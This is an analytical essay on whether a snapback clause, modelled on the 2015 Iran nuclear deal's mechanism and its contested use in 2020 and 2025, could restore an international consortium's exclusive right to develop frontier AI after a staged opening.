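# Snapback clauses as a model for reversing a staged AI opening

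## What is a snapback clause, and what would it reverse in AI?

A snapback clause is a provision in an agreement that brings back lifted restrictions after a stated event, unless someone acts to stop it. The best-known example is in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, which allowed UN sanctions on Iran to return if a party complained of a serious breach.

A snapback clause may be useful in governing artificial intelligence. Some writers want a single international consortium to hold the sole right to develop AI above an agreed limit for a time, with the field opening to others later. States that agreed to the opening would risk a newly admitted developer cheating, or a model doing serious damage, after the consortium's monopoly had ended. A snapback clause would restore the monopoly without a new treaty.

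### The clause and its relatives

A family curfew shows how a snapback clause works. Parents lift their daughter's ten o'clock curfew but decide in advance that if she comes home after midnight, it will apply again from the next evening unless they both agree to excuse the lateness. She comes home at one. Her father is furious and her mother wants to forgive her. They can't agree, so the curfew returns. If they had needed to agree on a punishment, she would still have no curfew.

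A sunset clause, by contrast, ends a restriction on a set date. The curfew ends on the daughter's eighteenth birthday, however she has behaved. A withdrawal right lets a party leave the agreement, which usually frees it from the restrictions too. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union had both: a fifteen-year term, and a right to leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put a country's supreme interests in jeopardy (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

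An ordinary penalty imposes a new burden, and somebody has to decide that it is deserved, as when parents take away their daughter's phone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes something between a penalty and a condition of access, under which only countries that an international AI agency judges compliant could import state-of-the-art AI chips. Losing that status would hurt a country, but the agency would first have to judge that the country was not complying.

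A return to exclusivity also differs from a penalty because it would affect every developer outside the consortium, including those that kept the rules, rather than only the offender. It would withdraw what the opening had granted, so that only the consortium could proceed. The curfew example doesn't show this difference because it involves only one daughter. If there were three, the clause would require all of them to be home at ten because one had stayed out too late.

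### An exclusive phase, then a staged opening

No exclusive consortium exists as of late 2026, so whether the opening of one could be made reversible depends on its design. The designs proposed so far include little detail on this.

They mostly set their threshold by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times more. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, but a regulator can check it before a training run begins, whereas governments often learn about a model's abilities after training, or even after release.

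*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the starkest version of an exclusive phase. A consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Development elsewhere would be illegal, and the signatory states would enforce the ban by making cloud-computing providers block training runs above a set size, which a footnote suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. That limit is low, since GPT-4 was already on the market when the proposal appeared and, by Belfield's figure, had taken about twenty times as much compute to train.

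Inside MAGIC, researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to more capable ones only after proving the first set safe. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with narrow scientific results such as medical breakthroughs. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't set out stages by which outside developers would regain the right to train models, so their plan has an exclusive phase and, as yet, no opening for a snapback clause to reverse.

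The philosopher Will MacAskill takes a looser approach in a draft treaty appended to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people.) The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy their way in. A member could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval, and under oversight to verify that the model would not become able to meaningfully automate AI research. The project's monopoly would therefore allow exceptions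 from the start, and its limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

Under MacAskill's proposal, a country that stays outside is in "good standing" if it verifiably has not tried to train above the limit without permission and has not attacked members, by cyberattack or otherwise. In return, it gets a fraction of the profits, paid access to models the project chooses to release, trade in AI-made products, and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country not in good standing gets none of this and loses all AI-related trade.

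This is the closest thing to a snapback in either plan, because a state that breaks a rule can lose what it gained. But the loss is not automatic. Whether a country is in good standing counts as a major decision, which takes two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. It could therefore block any motion to strip a country of its standing. It could also block enforcement against itself, since enforcement against members takes the same majority. MacAskill adds switches in the data centres to guard against American defection. Forethought presents the note as work in progress, and MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

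MacAskill's treaty is also meant to be temporary. Definitive arrangements would have to follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The model for this is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) traces how Intelsat lost its exclusivity in stages. The interim agreements of 1964 ruled out separate regional systems. The United States wanted to keep that rule in the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, but the final text kept only the language of a single system and included a procedure for setting up others. Intelsat faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and it became a private company in 2001. Its exclusivity was never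 restored, and it is hard to see what clause could have restored it once rival satellites and cables were in place.

The simplest staged opening for AI would raise the compute limit in steps. Finke describes the loosening of an AI agreement as a series of gradual increases, where a high enough limit amounts to ending the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that only a consortium may train models above 10^24 FLOP. After three years, its members let licensed developers go up to 10^25, and two years later up to 10^26. A snapback clause would return everyone outside the consortium to the 10^24 limit.

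Restoring the old limit on training compute would not restore the earlier situation, for two reasons. The first is open weights, the published parameters of a trained model, which anyone can copy and run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are open-weight models above MAGIC's limit, and a rule about new training runs does not affect the copies people already hold.

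The other is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, which rises as methods improve. If we assume for illustration that it tripled every year, then after five years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, or 243 times as much. The restored limit would then permit models stronger than any it originally allowed. A snapback clause that simply named the old figure would not correct for this, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time and MacAskill would let the project adjust it.

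### How the proposals handle the end of the limits

Writers on AI agreements have focused on the restrictions and said little about how they end. Finke, of ETH Zürich, is the exception, and begins with older treaties. Most of these concern weapons: START, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the ban on biological weapons, and the nuclear non-proliferation and prohibition treaties. The rest are environmental treaties, namely the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None of the treaties contains specific criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and should end. They mainly set out how a state can withdraw before then.

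States have used those provisions. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has invoked the exit clause of the Paris Agreement twice. North Korea gave notice under the non-proliferation treaty in 1993, took it back, and announced its departure again in 2003, though many other signatories still do not recognise that departure. Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed one party's notice to end the agreement for everyone. Because a snapback clause has to reimpose restrictions rather than free states from them, its drafters can copy little from these exits.

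Finke then considers several possible grounds for raising an AI compute limit, including a fixed date, expert consensus, the creation of a joint global AI project, and a period without AI-related incidents. The last is easy to verify, but Finke sees two problems with it. A lack of incidents under tight limits is weak evidence that development would be safe without them, and anyone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident on purpose. The second problem also applies to a snapback clause that an incident could trigger.

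Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement between the NATO states and China. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took around four months, and the signatories would need to be free to respond by then.

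Two features of this scheme would work poorly with a snapback clause. First, if the parties deadlock over an extension, the limits lapse, whereas under a snapback clause deadlock brings limits back. Second, the notice period is short. A state that expected a return to exclusivity could give notice and leave within four months, so the clause would have to take effect faster than that or freeze withdrawals once triggered. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a loose precedent for a freeze. As Finke notes, a state that tries to leave that treaty during an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends.

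Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training above 10^24 FLOP for everyone, including any consortium. They allow the thresholds to be changed after the agreement takes effect, but someone would have to decide to tighten them. One of their conditions for ending the ban is a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. Finke observes that such a project would still have to decide when to start and end further restrictions, but doesn't pursue the question.

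A search of the literature in late 2026 found no published AI proposal with a worked-out snapback clause, though one may exist. The search did find a few near misses. A proposal published by Uppsala University (2026) includes automatic triggers, but only for inspections. An anomaly in computing use would send inspectors in without any state having to accuse another, because states have tended not to demand inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. *The Closing Window* (2026) is about governments keeping the ability to restrict frontier AI later if they come to think its risks are unacceptable, but they would still have to agree to use that ability.

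*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses game theory to study a pause between two leading AI powers. In its model, a violation lifts restrictions instead of restoring them. A government that catches the other side cheating in time restarts its own development if recovering its strategic position is worth the extra cost and risk. Many agreements similarly release one side when the other breaches them. This remedy is reasonable when each party mainly fears falling behind, but poor when the parties fear the technology itself, because it adds a second dangerous project to the first.

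*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the only AI paper in the search that takes the Iran clause as a model. It is about how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One speculative option is "automatic degradation", in which key American assets, such as AI systems or military data centres, would lock or degrade without further decision if credible evidence showed that the United States had carried out a first strike. Patell and Guest cite the Iran clause as a structural precedent because its punishment takes effect automatically after a stated signal. They are unsure whether to copy the part that lets the Security Council vote to halt the punishment, since a state made powerful by AI might find a way to use it to escape, but a false alarm could be disastrous without it.

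## How was the Iran snapback designed to work?

The snapback clause is part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal that Iran concluded on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. For ten years, Iran would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main plant at Natanz. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, well below the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor these limits. Once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, the UN sanctions would end, along with most of the EU and American sanctions related to the nuclear programme.

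The Security Council had built up the UN sanctions on Iran in six resolutions between 2006 and 2010. A new resolution needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. If the Council lifted its sanctions and Iran then cheated, Russia or China could veto an attempt to reimpose them. In Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association traces the snapback clause to this worry.

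Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the JCPOA set out how a complaint reaches the UN Security Council. Paragraphs 10 to 15 of the Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal six days after its conclusion, set out what happens next. The resolution carries more legal weight because the Council's decisions bind every UN member, while the JCPOA describes its own measures as voluntary.

### From complaint to notification

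A complaint goes first to the Joint Commission, a committee of all the parties to the deal. It normally meets every quarter, but *Joint Commission*, a text from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), requires it to meet within a week if a party asks. The Commission has 15 days to settle the matter. If it fails, any party can pass the complaint to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days.

A three-member advisory board can review the complaint alongside the ministers or instead of them. Each side of the dispute appoints one member, and the third is independent. The board has 15 days to give a nonbinding opinion, and the Joint Commission then has up to five days to consider it. The whole stage takes at most 35 days unless the parties agree to extend it. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) notes that the JCPOA doesn't limit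 the number or length of extensions. But each extension requires consensus, so Iran could not use one to stall an unwilling complainant.

After that, the complainant decides what to do, and the snapback is automatic only once a government has decided to use it. If the outcome does not satisfy the complainant and it "deems" the problem to be "significant non-performance", it can stop carrying out some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both. Paragraphs 36 and 37 do not define significant non-performance, and no court or inspector has to confirm it. The IAEA must report to the Council if it has reasonable grounds for concern about Iran's compliance. Such a report would strengthen a complaint, but the clause does not require one.

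Any state in the deal could notify the Council of a breach. The EU could not, because it is not a state. Davenport counts only the six powers as possible complainants, although paragraph 10 of the resolution also lists Iran as a participant. By that wording, Iran could notify the Council too, but the only result would be the return of sanctions on Iran. Its practical remedy against a breach by the United States or Europe was to stop keeping its own promises.

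The two documents are not fully consistent. Under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, a notification must describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure. The resolution only "encourages" the parties to use that procedure, and its 30-day clock starts when the Council receives a notification from a "JCPOA participant State". These paragraphs also contain no rule for a participant that has left the deal, which mattered when the United States tried to use the clause in 2020.

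### The thirty days

Once the notification arrives, the Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Any member can submit the draft. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must submit one and put it to a vote before the 30 days are up.

If France had complained to the Joint Commission on 1 March, the Commission would have had until 16 March to resolve the dispute, the foreign ministers until 31 March, and the Commission again until 5 April. If France had notified the Security Council on 5 April, the sanctions would have returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of 5 May, 65 days after the complaint, unless the Council had adopted the resolution to keep them lifted. They would have returned whether the vote failed or was never held, so a Council president who delayed the vote would have helped France.

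France could also stop the process by itself. Under paragraph 13, the sanctions stay lifted if the complainant tells the Council within the 30 days that the problem has been resolved. The period therefore serves as a last negotiation in which Iran has to satisfy the complainant. The Council could also "decide otherwise" and prevent or change the return of the sanctions, but that would take an ordinary resolution, which France could veto.

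### Why one permanent member was enough

On 19 September 2025, after France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) had used the clause, the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) gives the count as four in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it failed. Under the snapback rule, this failure cleared the way for the sanctions to return.

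If the same fifteen governments had voted, with the same preferences, on an ordinary resolution to impose sanctions, the nine that opposed continued relief would have voted in favour, just enough to pass it. But China and Russia would have voted against, and either could have vetoed it. Iran would then have faced no UN sanctions, even though members favoured them by nine to four.

The clause even lets a single permanent member bring the sanctions back against the wishes of the other fourteen members. France, for example, could do so by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

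| What the fifteen members want | Ordinary vote to impose sanctions | Snapback vote to keep them lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Nine want sanctions; four, including China and Russia, do not; two abstain | 9 for, 4 against: vetoed, so no sanctions | 4 for, 9 against: too few votes, so sanctions return |
| France wants sanctions; fourteen do not | 1 for, 14 against: too few votes, so no sanctions | 14 for, 1 against: vetoed, so sanctions return |
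| Nobody wants sanctions | 0 for, 15 against: no sanctions | 15 for, 0 against: sanctions stay lifted |

The Iran snapback used a reverse veto, a voting rule under which restrictions return unless a resolution stops them. Any of the five permanent members could therefore end sanctions relief by vetoing that resolution. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a reversal of the burden, since supporters of relief have to win the vote. *Foreign Policy* (2020) said that preserving the relief required unanimity among the five, which is slightly too strong because a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

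The power to notify the Council was separate from the power to veto the resolution. Germany could notify the Council but had no veto. Without the support of a permanent member, it would have needed at least seven of the fifteen members to vote against the resolution or abstain, leaving no more than eight votes in favour. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China each had both powers, though it was hard to imagine Russia or China using them against Iran.

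### What came back, and on what terms

The clause has no partial response for a minor breach. Under paragraph 12, "all of the provisions" of the six old resolutions apply again as they did before. These include an embargo on conventional arms, restrictions on ballistic missiles, freezes on the assets of listed people and companies, and a demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. That demand is much stricter than the JCPOA, which let Iran enrich to 3.67 per cent. A snapback would therefore replace the deal Iran had broken with the demands that preceded it, rather than enforce the deal.

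The old package would also return in full, including any parts that had since expired. Resolution 2231 had kept the arms embargo for five years and the missile restrictions for eight, so a snapback in the ninth year would restore both. The main exceptions, which are narrow and set out in paragraphs 21 to 23, would still let other countries help Iran with agreed projects such as redesigning its Arak reactor and exporting its surplus uranium.

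Paragraph 12 brings back only six of the seven older resolutions that ended under the JCPOA. It leaves out Resolution 2224 of June 2015, which had renewed the mandate of the panel of experts, the independent specialists who reported to the UN on breaches of the sanctions. Snapback would therefore restore the restrictions automatically without restoring the renewal of the panel's mandate.

All this was possible because the Council already had a complete set of written rules, so governments did not have to negotiate what a sanction covered or which companies it applied to. A return to exclusivity in AI could work the same way only if the consortium's members kept the rules of the exclusive phase usable after the opening and adjusted the compute limit as algorithms improved.

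Paragraphs 14 and 15 protect people who did business with Iran while it was legal. The restored sanctions do not apply "with retroactive effect" to contracts signed before their return. Without this protection, few companies would have wanted to sign a long contract that a single government could make illegal in about two months. But to be protected, a contract must be consistent with the JCPOA, Resolution 2231 and the previous resolutions, which are the ones that snapback restores. A contract to sell tanks to Iran signed in 2022, after the arms embargo had lapsed, would have been consistent with Resolution 2231 at the time but not with the old embargo, so on a strict reading it would get no protection. The Council also encouraged governments to consult each other about unintended harm to businesses.

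Iran declared that if sanctions returned "in whole or in part", it would treat this as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments. The JCPOA records this statement, and paragraph 13 of the resolution "notes" it without agreeing that Iran would be entitled to stop. A government that used the snapback would therefore get the sanctions back but probably lose the limits on centrifuges and uranium that Iran had accepted in return for sanctions relief. Restoring only some sanctions was also unattractive, because Iran threatened to respond in the same way.

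For a small breach, then, the clause was close to useless. A complainant could withhold some of its own performance, such as by restoring a few national sanctions, but at the UN it could restore only all of the sanctions or none. For a large breach the threat was more credible, because if Iran had already abandoned most of the limits, there was less left to lose. *NIAC's Memo*, from an Iranian-American advocacy group that opposed using the clause in 2025, says it allowed any party to end the agreement unilaterally. That is a fair description of its effect, if Iran meant what it said.

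The clause was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, when the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear programme. Paragraph 8 ends every provision of Resolution 2231 ten years after the JCPOA's "Adoption Day", which Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* (2015) dates to 18 October 2015. Sanctions had to be back in force before the resolution ended, so a government had to notify the Council by about 17 September. If it began with a fresh complaint and used the full 35 days, it had to start by about mid-August.

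Iran's limits on enrichment and stockpiles were due to run for fifteen years, into early 2031. For the last five of those years, the other parties would have had no veto-proof way to bring back UN sanctions if Iran broke the limits.

Under paragraph 9, the ten-year termination does not occur if the old resolutions apply again before that date, so the restored sanctions have no end date. Once the 30-day reverse veto had restored them, lifting them would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could block indefinitely with an ordinary veto.

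### Why the negotiators accepted it

Laurent Fabius, then France's foreign minister, gives the most detailed account of the clause's origin in *La genèse de l'accord du 14 juillet 2015 sur le nucléaire iranien* (2016). He recalls that France and Russia had first favoured a single resolution under which the Council would lift sanctions in steps as Iran carried out its commitments. Iran wanted the UN sanctions lifted at once. At Montreux in early March 2015, the French delegation understood that this demand came from President Hassan Rouhani, who thought he could not defend the deal against conservatives in Tehran without it.

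Sanctions relief that came early had to be easy to reverse, or Iran would lose nothing by cheating later. In March the Americans supported some kind of snapback but, according to Fabius, would not circulate a draft. He thought the commitments under their approach were only weakly binding and feared that Iran could use the Joint Commission to escape them. He also wondered whether Russia, usually conservative about the Council's precedents, would accept such a scheme. At the Lausanne talks that ended on 2 April, he proposed the reverse veto to the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and the six powers adopted it.

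The snapback appealed to France because it could restore the sanctions even if other permanent members objected. Gérard Araud, its ambassador in Washington, had previously represented France at the UN, where he spent "days and nights" looking for compromises that often proved impossible. In the Atlantic Council's *Snapback*, which he wrote while Congress was reviewing the deal in 2015, he called the "inversed veto procedure" a key part of the agreement and expected it to give Iran a strong reason to comply.

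The Russian and Iranian accounts are harder to trust, because both date from the autumn of 2025, when the sanctions had just returned and each side wanted to blame the other. At a news conference reproduced in Iran Watch's *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's remarks and answers to media questions* (2025), Lavrov said Iran had accepted the "exotic" mechanism because it was confident that it would never violate the deal and had not imagined that the United States would be the one to leave, as it did in 2018. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lavrov*, he later said that the Iranian foreign minister, Javad Zarif, had settled the clause directly with his American counterpart, John Kerry. Lavrov called the clause a legal trap but said Russia had "no grounds to object" because Iran had agreed to it.

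Zarif accused Lavrov of lying. According to Iran International, he told Iranian media that Russia and France had proposed a very bad plan for the old UN resolutions and that Iran had worked hard to replace it. He defended the final mechanism as a way to prevent any one country from using its veto to block or extend sanctions. One veto was enough to bring sanctions back, so his defence makes more sense as a comparison with gradual relief, where a permanent member could have vetoed each step.

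The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The bad plan in Zarif's account may well have been the step-by-step resolution that Fabius says France and Russia preferred. Kerry and Zarif could have settled the final details after Lausanne, since Fabius writes that those talks ended without agreement on the snapback's exact terms. Fabius had his own reason to claim the credit, but he published his account in 2016, before anyone had tried to use the clause or needed a scapegoat.

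None of these accounts fully explains why Russia and China agreed to suspend the protection that their vetoes gave Iran, but the text contains some likely reasons. The exception covered one country and would end after ten years, a limit Iran was still insisting on in June. Under paragraph 27, the JCPOA's provisions also set no precedent for any other state or for international law. Russia and China were therefore not accepting a general rule that could later apply to themselves or another ally. The design can still be copied into a new treaty, but the wording suggests that the drafters would have been reluctant to see it become normal.

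Critics in 2015 attacked the clause from opposite sides. Iranian hardliners objected that Zarif had accepted a mechanism that could bring the sanctions back. US Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat who opposed the deal, thought the snapback would be cumbersome to use. He argued that the United States could restore all the UN sanctions by itself, but a serious breach might deserve only some of them, and restoring only some would require other countries' cooperation. If the United States insisted on restoring them all and other governments found that too harsh, they might not comply.

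## Why did the snapback attempt of 2020 fail and that of 2025 go through?

Governments have tried to use the Iran clause twice. In August 2020 the United States notified the Security Council of a serious Iranian breach, but nearly all the other members treated the notification as void because the United States had left the deal two years earlier. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent a similar notification, and a month later the sanctions returned despite protests from Iran, Russia and China. The wording of the clause was the same both times, but the complainants of 2025 were still in the deal, and this time the Council's president accepted that the thirty-day period had begun.

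### The American attempt

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran kept to its limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By the summer of 2020, the administration's most urgent worry was that the UN arms embargo on Iran would lapse on 18 October. On 14 August it asked the Council to extend the embargo, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo invoked the snapback, which would restore all the old UN sanctions, including the embargo.

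Only a "JCPOA participant State" can notify the Council, so the Americans had to show that they were still one. Kelly Craft, the US ambassador to the UN, set out their argument in her *Letter dated 21 August 2020*. Paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants". Craft read this as a definition "fixed in content and fixed over time". The Council could have limited the right to states currently in the deal, but it had not. It had clearly thought about limits, because the word "State" in paragraph 11 excludes the European Union, which paragraph 10 also names. She concluded that only a new resolution could remove a name.

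Craft also answered the objection that a country cannot claim rights under a deal it has broken. She replied that the JCPOA was a political arrangement without legal force, so the United States had broken no law by ceasing to carry it out. The resolution bound governments only where the Council "decides" something, and it merely "endorses" the JCPOA. The Council can plainly make an annexed document binding, as it did in 2013 when it decided that Syria "shall comply" with an annexed decision about its chemical weapons.

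Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, objected to the US attempt in 2020. According to Security Council Report, their main ground was that the United States was no longer a participant in the JCPOA. Trump's memorandum of May 2018 was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". Kelly Craft, the US ambassador to the UN, avoided that language and described the 2018 decision as ending sanctions relief for Iran.

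Suppose a club's rulebook names its eight founders as "the members" and lets any member call a special meeting. One founder resigns. On Craft's reading, she could keep calling meetings until the club rewrote the rulebook. It is unclear from the rulebook whether she is still a member, though most people would say she stopped being one when she resigned.

Craft's case was therefore stronger on the wording alone than its reception suggests. It looks weaker when read with the rest of paragraph 10, which names the participants to encourage them to settle disputes through the JCPOA's own procedures. Those procedures start in the Joint Commission, where the United States no longer had a seat. The paragraph's drafters seem to have assumed that every participant it named would stay in the deal.

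The objectors could not defeat the Americans in a vote, because the United States would have vetoed any draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Indonesia, which held the Council presidency in August, declined to take any further step because the members did not agree. Niger, which followed in September, submitted no draft either. If the notification was valid, the sanctions would return anyway, since they do so without a vote, as Craft pointed out at the end of her letter. The objectors therefore had to maintain that the thirty days had never begun.

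On 19 September Pompeo announced that the sanctions had returned. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that he would not act while it was uncertain whether the process had started, so the UN did not revive the sanctions committee or its lists of targets. The United States imposed some new sanctions of its own, but nearly all other governments continued as before, and the arms embargo expired on schedule in October. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the American claim.

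### The European attempt

The E3 had complained about Iran to the Joint Commission in January 2020 but then suspended the process. Talks on reviving the deal collapsed in 2022. By May 2025 Iran had more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the JCPOA allowed, including over 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. In June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors.

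In July, the E3 offered Iran a limited extension of Resolution 2231, and with it the snapback, which they would support if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The three foreign ministers described the offer in a letter of 8 August, which the British government published as *Iran nuclear* (2025). They wrote that Iran had not replied and that they were prepared to use the snapback if there was no solution by the end of August.

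France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Their letter (*Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*) said that each was acting "individually in our national capacity". The phrase was probably a precaution, because paragraph 11 gives the right to notify to a state, and the E3 is a group of states. Separate notifications also meant that if one were disqualified, the other two would still stand.

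On 8 September 2025, South Korea, which held the Council presidency that month, introduced the draft resolution that the clause requires. The preamble, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Triggers "Snapback" to Reinstate Sanctions on Iran* (2025), describes the E3's letter as containing notifications "made pursuant to paragraph 11". South Korea thus accepted the E3's notification as valid under the clause, whereas Indonesia and Niger had declined to accept the US notification in 2020.

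South Korea delayed scheduling a vote because negotiations were continuing. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. But Security Council Report notes that the agreement set Iran no deadlines and that nobody could have verified its implementation before the thirty days ran out. A call between the ministers on 17 September also failed. Two days later the Council rejected South Korea's draft by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, so the sanctions were set to return.

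Russia and China had meanwhile proposed a six-month extension of the JCPOA and Resolution 2231, to 18 April 2026. Russia's first version, of 24 August, would also have barred the Council from any substantive discussion of the Iranian file for the whole period. Several members objected that this would stop the E3 from using the snapback. Russia and China removed the passage, but their text still required nothing of Iran in return.

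The Russian and Chinese draft to delay the sanctions failed on 26 September 2025, with every country voting as it had a week before. The speeches in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* suggest that some opponents objected more to the missing conditions than to the delay. Slovenia wanted precisely defined conditions. Sierra Leone welcomed the Cairo agreement but found no concrete, time-bound steps in the draft. France said that Iran had refused even to be open about the location of some 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. The E3 and the UN Secretariat treated them as restored from that moment, although Russia's representative had already told the Council that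 there would be no snapback.

### Had the E3 lost the right by breaking the deal themselves?

Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyanskiy circulated a detailed legal case against the E3 in his *Letter dated 11 August 2025*. He argued that a party failing to meet its obligations under an agreement cannot claim rights under it, and cited the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia. His main example was the Europeans' failure to lift further sanctions on 18 October 2023, as the JCPOA required. He also accused them of going along with the American sanctions since 2018. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, went further and said that the E3 had forfeited their status as participants.

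The E3 claimed in their August letter that they had "continuously complied" with their commitments, which is hard to reconcile with their decision to keep sanctions in October 2023. Paragraph 36 of the JCPOA gave them a better defence, because it lets a party with an unresolved complaint stop carrying out its own commitments. If their complaint of January 2020 was valid, they could keep the sanctions as a remedy. Russia used the same paragraph to defend Iran's extra enrichment as a lawful response to the American withdrawal. The E3 replied that Iran had started the dispute procedure only in July 2020, more than a year after it began breaking the limits. Each side accused the other of taking the remedy without following the procedure.

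Paragraph 11 does not require the complainant to have kept the deal, nor does it support Araghchi's claim that breaches cancel a state's participation. Anyone could also check that the E3, unlike the United States in 2020, had never announced that they were leaving the deal and had kept attending the Joint Commission. A government could therefore reject Craft's argument in 2020 and accept the European notification in 2025 without contradicting itself.

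Polyanskiy's principle might still apply as a general rule of law, although the clause gives no court the power to decide. To strengthen it, he argued that the JCPOA had become binding when the UN Security Council annexed it to a resolution that refers to members' duty to carry out its decisions. But the Council only "endorses" the JCPOA and "urges" its implementation in the resolution's first paragraph, so Craft's argument was stronger on this point. Russia's argument would also have made Iran's breaches illegal, unless the American withdrawal excused them.

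The foreign ministers of Iran, China and Russia had a stronger point about fairness. In a joint letter, which Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs quotes in *Joint letter by the foreign ministers of Iran China and Russia* (2025), they wrote that using the snapback would "reward the US withdrawal". The United States had abandoned the agreement first, Iran had waited a year before responding, and the clause could restore UN sanctions only on Iran. Because the clause depends on what one complainant believes, it provides no way to weigh provocation. But a clause that only a blameless party could use would also work badly. When an agreement starts to fail, one side's breach tends to lead to the other's, so the accused could answer every complaint with one of its own.

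### Had they skipped the dispute procedure?

Russia also argued that the E3 could not go to the Council before finishing the procedure in paragraph 36. According to Polyanskiy, the parties had discovered in 2020 that this procedure was too vague to use, because it did not explain when the countdown began, which days counted, or how a case passed from one stage to the next. He said the parties had to fill these gaps by consensus and never did, and that the Joint Commission had never decided to activate the procedure. A Russian foreign ministry statement passed on in his *Letter dated 29 August 2025* added that the Commission had not met to consider the E3's complaint.

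The E3's notification gives a different account. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief and coordinator of the Commission, acknowledged the E3's complaint on 14 January 2020, the day they made it. The participants then agreed to allow more time. The Commission met on 26 February to follow up and registered "serious concerns" about Iran's nuclear commitments. It met again in September and December, including once at ministerial level.

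The E3 have the stronger argument on whether the procedure had started. Polyanskiy himself wrote that it begins when one participant refers an issue to the Commission. If it also needed a consensus decision, Iran, as a member of the Commission, could have blocked every complaint against itself.

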